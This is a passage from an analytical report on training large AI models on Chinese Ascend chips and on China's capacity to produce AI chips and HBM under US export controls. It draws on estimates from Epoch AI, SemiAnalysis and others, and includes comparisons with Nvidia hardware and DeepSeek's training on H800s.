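### How long the run took

The total computation follows from the active parameters, since the other 97% of the model does nothing for a given token:

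6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

If every parameter had been active, the run would have needed 33 times as much computation. The formula leaves out some work, including most of the attention calculation, so the run probably used somewhat more computation than estimated.

To get from there to a number of days, one divides by the useful speed of the cluster:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × productive share × 86,400)

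The productive share is the fraction of elapsed time in which training moves forward, rather than being lost to failures, restarts and other delays. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham do not state the peak speed they used, but 400 trillion operations per second, near the upper end of published figures for the 910B family, reproduces their answer. Fifty thousand such chips have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 6 × 10^18 at 30% utilisation. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes a little over 19 days of uninterrupted training. If the productive share is 59%, near the middle of the assumed range, training takes 33 days. The ends of the range give 26 and 49 days.

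Meituan's figures suggest a run of similar length. 杨 gives a steady throughput of more than a trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens would take about five weeks. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a software company's summary of Meituan's engineering notes, says the run lasted "more than a month". Using 50,000 chips for 33 days amounts to about 1.7 million accelerator-days, which barely qualifies as "millions".

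This agreement supports the 33-day figure much more strongly than the assumptions behind it, because utilisation and productive share affect the result only through their product. Any pair that multiplies to about 18% would give the same figure, including 18% utilisation with almost no interruptions. xyzlabs relays a Chinese report that utilisation exceeded 30%, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say Meituan has not disclosed it.

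Meituan's claimed training speed is close to the one in Huawei's earlier paper. Pangu Ultra MoE trained at 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 chips, or roughly 21 million tokens per chip per day. Meituan's trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips comes to 20 million. LongCat-2.0 has somewhat more active parameters, so Meituan got slightly more computation out of each chip than Huawei had a year before, which is about what one would expect from a capable team with better software. An invented or heavily exaggerated claim would be unlikely to come so close. Still, no outsider has inspected the cluster. Meituan has released the model's weights, so anyone can confirm how large it is and what it can do, but not which chips it was trained on.

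A developer using H100s could do the same job in about the same time with 10,000 chips, a fifth as many as Meituan used.

Meituan's most impressive claim may be that the run finished with no rollbacks, so engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy because training had gone wrong. Meituan also reported cutting the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raising utilisation by a factor of 1.5. Without a starting point for either figure, readers cannot tell how the cluster's reliability compared with that of one built from Nvidia chips.

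### How Meituan fitted the model to its chips

Memory was the main bottleneck, according to TechRadar's report on Meituan's account. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because the chips must store every expert, even those a given token doesn't use. At 16 bits each, 1.6 trillion weights take up 3.2 terabytes, enough to fill 50 chips with 64 gigabytes each. Training needs several times more memory because the chips also hold the corrections to the weights, running averages of past corrections, and the intermediate results of each step.

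Meituan dealt with this partly through methods that Huawei had also used. According to i-SCOOP, a technology site, the software discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, which saved memory but required more computation. When a chip was about to run out of memory, the software moved data off it. It also split the running averages across the chips instead of keeping a full copy on each.

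The engineers divided the work among the chips in six ways at once. Five are standard methods, such as giving different chips different experts, layers or slices of the data. Meituan added the sixth for a table of 135 billion parameters, an unusual part of the model that stores information about common sequences of up to five tokens. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, but the table is far too large for a single chip.

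The superpods helped with communication. Fast links connect every machine in a pod to every other, and slower network connections run between pods. Meituan credits this layout with about 30% more pre-training throughput. The model's structure also hides some of the remaining delay. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on the predecessor of LongCat-2.0, describes a shortcut that lets one part of each layer calculate while tokens are still travelling to the experts in another part.

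Meituan wrote deterministic kernels to catch wrong results. Chips normally add up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the total vary slightly with the order. Deterministic kernels fix the order, so two runs of the same step should agree to the last bit, and any difference points to a fault.

Not all of this was a response to export controls. Extreme sparsity, for instance, is not unique to Chinese hardware. xyzlabs gives almost identical proportions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, and developers everywhere use sparse models because they are cheaper. The memory-saving methods are also standard, although Meituan had to rely on them more heavily. Because the chips were weaker, Meituan mainly needed more engineering time and a larger cluster.

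### How good LongCat-2.0 is

Meituan published a comparison with the leading Western models of the time. A selection:

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering tasks) | 59.5 | 54.2 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 70.8 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 79.9 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
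| GPQA-diamond (hard science questions) | 88.9 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

On these figures, LongCat-2.0 was competitive at programming and slightly behind in science and web research. However, Meituan tested its own model and took most of the rival models' scores from their developers' reports, so the testing conditions differ. LongCat-2.0 did less well in third-party tests, which placed it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from Google's cheapest line of models, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. A preview version had become one of the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but Tabbit notes that the preview was free.

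The chips probably account for little of this gap. A correct training run should give nearly the same model on any hardware, as Meta found when it trained tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD chips. LongCat-2.0 probably trails because its training run was modest by the standards of 2026 and because Meituan's team is new to the work, having released its first model only in late 2025. Chinese hardware matters mostly because it limits how much computation a developer can use.

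### Post-training and the case of DeepSeek V4

Everything so far concerns pre-training. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. People who claim that a model "was trained on Huawei chips" often don't distinguish between these stages. The two are very different achievements, because pre-training starts from random weights and requires keeping a whole cluster synchronized for weeks, while post-training starts from a model that already works.

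DeepSeek V4 is the most important example of the confusion. When DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Huawei's statement did not specify which stage of training. In a transcript of a private investor meeting that leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly put the company's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but they do not think the evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips.

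The number of chips doesn't rule out DeepSeek training V4 on Chinese chips. Based on their estimates for Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, 16,000 chips would need about nine weeks for a run the size of LongCat's. But the 950DT only becomes available in late 2026, well after V4 came out, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham observe that DeepSeek still seems to reserve its Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs.

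The evidence that Ascend chips can post-train a model like V4 is much better, because another organisation has done it and published the details. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a CloudMatrix 384 system with 910C chips. Full-parameter training adjusts all 1.6 trillion of the model's weights, whereas less demanding methods adjust a small set of added ones.

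With the publicly available software, utilisation was only 11.67%. Communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time. Among the calculations, the worst offender was DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves arithmetic by having each token consult only a selection of earlier ones. The selected tokens lie scattered through memory, so the chips spent their time fetching data while their arithmetic units sat mostly idle. This family of kernels used about a quarter of the calculation time, more than the main matrix multiplications. (Meituan's version of sparse attention picks tokens that lie next to each other in memory, which avoids some of the problem.)

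The institute's engineers then rearranged how they split the model, shifted work between the Ascend chips and the ordinary processors beside them, and had an AI agent help rewrite the slow kernels. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, nearly three times the starting figure. The training was meant to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources, and the model's average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

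So the hardware can update every weight of a very large model and improve it. But the training was narrow, and its final stage used only about 10,000 examples, so it shows little about whether the same system could run for weeks on trillions of tokens.

Post-training is nevertheless a growing part of training, and it suits Ascend chips fairly well. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted answers and learns from those that succeed. Generating them is the same operation as serving users, and separate copies of the model can do it without waiting for each other. A company with few Nvidia chips can therefore generate the answers on Ascend chips and save the Nvidia chips for pre-training. This makes export controls less effective even if no Chinese chip ever pre-trains a leading model.

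### How many Ascend chips replace one Nvidia chip

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300, from the generation after the H100, does as much training as eight to ten of Huawei's 910C or 950DT chips. The gap is much smaller by other measures. A GB300 has about twice the memory and memory speed of a 950DT, roughly five times the raw arithmetic speed, and about three times the inference throughput. Liang reportedly told his investors that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's, which is reasonable for inference but far too favorable to Huawei for training.

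The training figure comes from a model of the two systems, not a side-by-side test. In that model, a fivefold gap in raw speed becomes an eight- to tenfold gap in delivered training because an Ascend cluster turns only about half to three-fifths as much of its peak speed into finished training as an Nvidia cluster does. That estimate may now be too pessimistic. The T-Rex utilisation of 34% is not far below the 40% of a well-run Nvidia job, and if Meituan's cluster was as stable as the company reports, it lost less time to failures than the analysts allow for. The true gap in delivered training could be closer to six- or sevenfold, which would still put Chinese developers at a serious disadvantage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai who said Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading chips.

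More chips, electricity and time can make up for a disadvantage of this kind, as they did for Meituan at 10^25 FLOP. A treaty or control that relied on Chinese hardware being unable to reach that level would already have failed. The same cluster would need almost eleven months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and nine years to reach 10^27. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final training run takes a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model, and that the rest goes to experiments, smaller trial models and post-training. If that holds for LongCat-2.0, the whole project used the equivalent of all 50,000 chips for at least five and a half months.

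They think 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-series chips, available for most of a year, could support the development of a model with a little over twice LongCat's training computation. Using ten or a hundred times LongCat's computation would take clusters of several hundred thousand chips or more. When training a mixture-of-experts model, one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Neither Huawei's nor Meituan's runs tested training on clusters that large, and it is unclear whether China could make enough chips to build one.

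## Can China make enough substitute chips?

China can make enough AI chips for several training runs of LongCat-2.0's size at once, but far too few to match American output. By the estimate given earlier, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even that overstates what China can make on its own, because more than two-fifths of Huawei's total depends on memory that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad.

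### Logic, memory and packaging

A finished AI chip is a package holding several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of HBM sit beside them, each made of eight or more memory dies joined through vertical holes filled with copper. Another piece of silicon underneath carries thousands of fine wires between logic and memory. These three parts need different factory machines, and the controls on those machines vary a lot.

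The constraints are tightest for logic chips. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a wafer, the silicon disc that a factory later cuts into dies. Chinese firms can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet ones. These need several exposures to print the densest layers, which takes longer and adds chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production, of the 7-nanometre (7 nm) class, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's new Rubin generation. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

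The controls on tools have large gaps, though. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that the NXT:1980, a deep-ultraviolet machine from the Dutch company ASML, can make 7 nm-class chips and was still allowed into China, even into some SMIC plants. Japan and the Netherlands often copy new American controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would press allied governments to align their controls with American ones.

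Export controls cover only some of the steps in making high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A Chinese factory needs a licence to get the American firm Lam Research's machine for etching the vertical holes, but not to get Tokyo Electron's. The controls cover tools for filling the holes with copper, but not most tools for cutting and bonding the dies. Since December 2024 the United States has also restricted exports of finished HBM to China, including HBM made in Korea.

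Packaging is the least restricted of the three. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, so China has experience and reasonable access to the tools.

### Why die size matters so much

Specks and printing errors fall more or less at random across a wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, the share of dies that work, known as the yield, falls exponentially with area:

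yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's phone chips, which measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, there are about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's largest, would work.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The formula gives them a yield of 18%. For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each die to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the yield to 35% and so doubles the working silicon from every wafer. (The 70% is an assumption, and designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so SMIC's real yields will differ.)

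The smaller dies lowered the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, noted that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C before it, and suggested that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. Epoch AI gave much the same explanation, that Huawei gave up speed for yield.

Patel and colleagues nevertheless forecast that logic would stop being the limit by the end of 2025. They expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to reach 45,000 wafers a month by then, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that Huawei could get millions of Ascend dies from 20,000 or fewer. Huawei is also building its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

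### Dies from Taiwan and memory from Korea

Huawei's output up to 2025 is weak evidence of what China can make, because so many of the parts were foreign. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei through front companies. Epoch AI describes one of these, Sophgo, as a shell company and estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers through it in 2024.

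That was enough for everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one logic die, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. These chips needed around 2 million logic dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so not every chip had a Taiwanese die, but McGuire thinks it possible that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs came from SMIC. One teardown of a 910C found logic from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

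Huawei got most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally. The US announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. With earlier purchases and other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. China obtained more usable HBM during the four-week notice period than its own industry has yet produced.

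The foundry rule of January 2025, described earlier, closed the route that Huawei had used to get its logic dies, but only after TSMC had made them. The Ascend dies would have exceeded the rule's limit of about 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made with a process of the same class, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, a single Ascend die of 665 square millimetres would have about 44 billion. Eight months after the rule, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting networking chips and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. That would free capacity at SMIC to make Ascend dies.

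Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ in large part because only some include these foreign parts. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips, which may be a fair estimate of purely domestic production. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 includes the stockpiles.

### CXMT's slow start in HBM

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest memory maker, is now the world's fourth-largest supplier of ordinary computer memory. HBM is much harder to make because a fault in one layer or connection can ruin the whole stack.

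The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported at the end of October that CXMT had sent samples to chip designers and would begin limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to start nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, and one of Reuters' sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

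A company would be unlikely to start production at such yields unless its customers were desperate. Chinese chipmakers have been buying restricted HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, and Huawei and three rivals raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%. During trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls. According to Patel and colleagues, it did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, which is fairly good evidence that Chinese officials thought HBM was the bottleneck.

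Huawei says it has its own HBM but hasn't said who makes it. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Days later, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported a Huawei design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean memory now in mass production. A good design would help, but it doesn't solve the problem of yield.

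### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Because memory is the scarce part, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support, then converts them into H100 equivalents (H100e). A 950 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 0.51 H100e. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit decimal format used for that comparison, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead and counts a 910C as about 0.8 H100e.

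| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
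| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to about 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e), because the average one has nearly the computing power of four H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast, so its total computing power is 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, this figure reaches 6%.

Earlier forecasters missed the 950PR, the largest row in the table. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 because CXMT could make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM. But later that month Huawei published a roadmap that included the 950PR, which uses a cheaper memory, probably similar to that in phones and laptops. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for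 leading models. The 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Huawei sells it for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Training and writing answers need faster memory.

The rows for smuggling are the least certain. Epoch AI infers them partly from jumps in the published revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls them speculative. The row for Chinese HBM now looks optimistic, because CXMT's HBM3E has arrived so late. But if none of the 240,000 chips in that row were made, the total would still be about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

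### Forecasts to 2030

The stockpile should run out this year, so Epoch AI's projections for later years estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. They start from SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. XMC adds a tenth as much. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets all of XMC's output and a share of CXMT's that falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also allows five months for a wafer to become a finished chip.

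On these assumptions, Huawei makes around 1 million H100e in 2028, which is barely more than its total for 2026 and about 1% of Nvidia's 2028 output. CXMT therefore has to expand very fast just to replace the foreign memory.

Epoch AI also splits the gap between Nvidia and an all-Chinese Ascend supply into two factors:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large.
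- In 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM and gets 9 times as much from each gigabyte, so its output is about 100 times as large.

By 2028, Huawei's slow chips hold it back nearly as much as its lack of memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM that year as Chinese makers supplied to it, its output would rise to only about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Smuggling that much HBM would cost over $40 billion even at a low price of $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

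The only estimate for 2030 is a rough calculation. It assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100e that year. Nvidia would produce about seven times as many in 2028.

McGuire reached similar percentages in December 2025 by a different method, starting from guesses about chip production instead of memory. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. His aggressive case doubles those numbers, which would give Huawei 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire was arguing against selling H200s to China, so he had a reason to make Huawei look weak, but his aggressive case is generous, with more Ascends in 2026 than Epoch AI's median. The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both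 use the companies' own roadmaps for the speed of future chips.

Neither comparison includes other chipmakers, and adding them doesn't help China much. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing production, which would put the national total for 2026 at around 1.1 million H100e. On the American side, McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone added a third to Nvidia's total in 2025.

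The most optimistic forecasts for China assume that memory stops limiting chip production. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM to match SMIC's logic capacity, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. They also thought that CXMT, once it had the right tools, could eventually make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year using less than half of its wafers.

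CXMT has the money to expand. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. But much of this came from high prices for ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage. Moving wafers to HBM would mean giving up profitable sales of products that are easier to make, so a fast conversion may need government pressure.

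Huawei's projected output over the next two years thus depends most on assumptions about how quickly CXMT raises its yield and converts its factories. It also depends on how much HBM arrives illegally and whether Huawei keeps making chips without HBM. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of its later projections, but another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add nearly 40% to the 2028 figure. Huawei's share depends just as much on Nvidia's growth, and Nvidia faces a memory shortage too.

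### Faster releases, larger systems and stacked logic

Huawei has responded by bringing its next chip forward. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said that the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and that the 970 and 980 would follow in 2028 and 2029. Huawei also admitted that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

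Releasing the 960 earlier may add little to the total computing power Huawei can produce. 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, reports that a system of 4,096 of these chips will perform up to 8 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second and have a petabyte of HBM. Each chip would be about twice as fast as a 950DT and have some 250 gigabytes of memory, compared with 96 gigabytes in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore yield about a quarter less computing power in 960s than in 950DTs, unless Huawei also sells a 960 with less memory.

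Huawei's second approach is to link more chips. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips so that any of them can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 Ascend chips, but with slower links. The planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would connect 8,192, but only in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups. Data travelling between distant chips must share links that may be congested, so programmers must keep most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works.

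Even so, customers are buying Huawei's linked systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, attributes the same number to the Ascend 950, which is hard to believe because the 950 system that Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, and a thousand of those systems would need about as many 950s as Epoch AI expects for the whole year. A thousand CloudMatrix 384s would need 384,000 910Cs, which fits the production estimates. Linking chips doesn't increase the supply, though it makes better use of them, particularly for mixture-of-experts models.

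Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5–7 nm-class transistors can hold up to twice as many as one layer in the same area, without better lithography. Huawei has started with a phone chip and reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre. The first Ascend with stacked logic isn't due until 2030.

Yield is again the main difficulty. A factory that bonds whole wafers face to face can't discard the bad dies first, and a stack works only if both of its dies do. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Heat is also a problem, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps 10. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools, so stacking is one of the few ways China can still make faster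 chips. But Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei.

### Enough for what?

China already has plenty of chips for a single training run. LongCat-2.0's cluster had a combined speed of about 20,000 H100e, so Huawei's output in 2026 would equip more than 40 such clusters, although the 950PRs would be poor for training. The earlier formula for the length of a run, with 30% utilisation and 60% of the time productive, implies that a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 82,000 910Cs, a fifth of those Epoch AI expects this year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need 820,000, three-quarters of all the 910Cs estimated for 2025 and 2026. Nobody has shown that Ascends can maintain that efficiency in such large clusters.

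But Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run is only a fifth of the work behind a leading model. If so, a project with a final run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy those 82,000 chips for about 16 months. The same supply of chips also has to run finished models for hundreds of millions of people. Memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic for that work, and Huawei compares slightly better with Nvidia on bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the output Huawei could sustain with Chinese HBM, measured by bandwidth, would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

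China's developers therefore can't match the combined research, training and services of their American rivals with domestic chips this decade, unless Epoch AI's forecasts are wrong by a very large factor. But export controls on chips and tools would not stop Beijing from giving a fifth of one year's chips to a single project, though this would leave other Chinese companies with less computing power for their own models and users.

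## Can weaker or scattered chips replace a cluster of restricted ones?

A developer who can't get enough Ascends can turn to Nvidia chips slow enough to be legal, gaming cards, ordinary processors, or chips spread over many sites. All of these can do AI work, and some have trained good models. But it takes many more weak chips to replace a large cluster, and the largest model that volunteers have trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier model.

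### Chips designed to fit the rule

The October 2022 rule did not cover chips with slow links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept the arithmetic speed the same. In China, the A800 replaced the A100, and the H800 replaced the H100. Only the links inside a server, which normally holds eight chips, became slower. The network between servers could still be as fast as anyone else's.

The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and restricted both chips, so Nvidia cut computing speed instead of link speed in the H20. That chip has only 15% of the H100's peak computing speed, but its links are just as fast and it has more memory.

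| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Links to neighbouring chips (gigabytes per second) | Legal to sell to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 600 | Until 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 80 | 400 | Until late 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 900 | Never |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 400 | Until late 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 900 | Until April 2025 |

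Making such a chip costs the designer little. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says that Nvidia disabled links and computing cores to produce these versions, and that Intel did the same to its AI chips.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-known model trained on slowed-down chips is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The usual rule of thumb gives:

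6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold. Pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and the later stages brought the total to 2.79 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and said the figure left out all earlier research and test runs.

These numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training compute to the model and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. It also concluded that DeepSeek's design follows the known relationship between a model's size, its data and its computation.

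DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links in several ways. They scheduled the work so that chips calculated on one part of the data while another part was still travelling, so nearly all of the communication happened during calculation. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the space of 16-bit ones. They also saved enough memory to avoid splitting single matrix multiplications across chips, the arrangement that depends most on the links Nvidia had slowed.

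*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's 2.79 million H800-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. Nearly all of that difference comes from the design of the model. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as the 37 billion DeepSeek uses, and it trained on a similar amount of text. Each H800 therefore did about as much useful work per hour as each of Meta's H100s. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic helped, since both chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek had to do a lot of engineering to work around the H800's slower links, but it apparently lost very little computing power to them.

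### Does better software defeat hardware limits?

A month before DeepSeek released V3, Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that limits on chip performance were futile because better software keeps making weak chips more useful. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese internet company Tencent that was trained on H20s, according to its documentation. To train it, Tencent used a mixture of experts, 16-bit numbers, and Microsoft's software for splitting a model across many chips. The H20's large memory also helped, because each chip could hold more of the model.

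The only evidence that Tencent used H20s is its own statement. Gupta and colleagues also examined the training code, but it shows only that Tencent used a fairly modern Nvidia data-centre chip, which could equally have been an A100 or an H100. They also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but for arithmetic the correct figure is 15%, so Tencent needed more than six H20s to match each H100. At that ratio, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same 54 days.

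DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that software can overcome hardware limits. The H800 chips it was trained on were nearly top chips, with the same peak speed as the H100, and they were legal only because the 2022 rule tested for the wrong thing. DeepSeek's success shows that the rule was badly drawn, but we can learn much less from it about chips that are actually slow.

The other reply is that software savings help everyone. American companies can also use mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek published its methods for anyone to copy. A company with 100,000 chips that adopts a method twice as efficient gains as much, proportionally, as a company with 2,000. Kryś, Sharma and Egan make this point about training methods that need less communication in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), and expect the largest computing companies to stay ahead. The exception is work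 that only compensates for a handicap. Hiding the delay of slow links helps a company with fast links less, so such work narrows the gap a little.

DeepSeek never treated software as a full replacement for chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that bans on chip shipments were the company's problem and that money never had been. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), contrasts the company's 2,048 chips with the tens or hundreds of thousands in its rivals' clusters. In 2026, Chinese developers were still talking about limited computing "all the time", according to an analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

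Better software therefore matters most when a rule is meant to keep a certain ability out of reach altogether. If the rule is meant to keep one country behind another, efficiency gains that both can use make little difference.

### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

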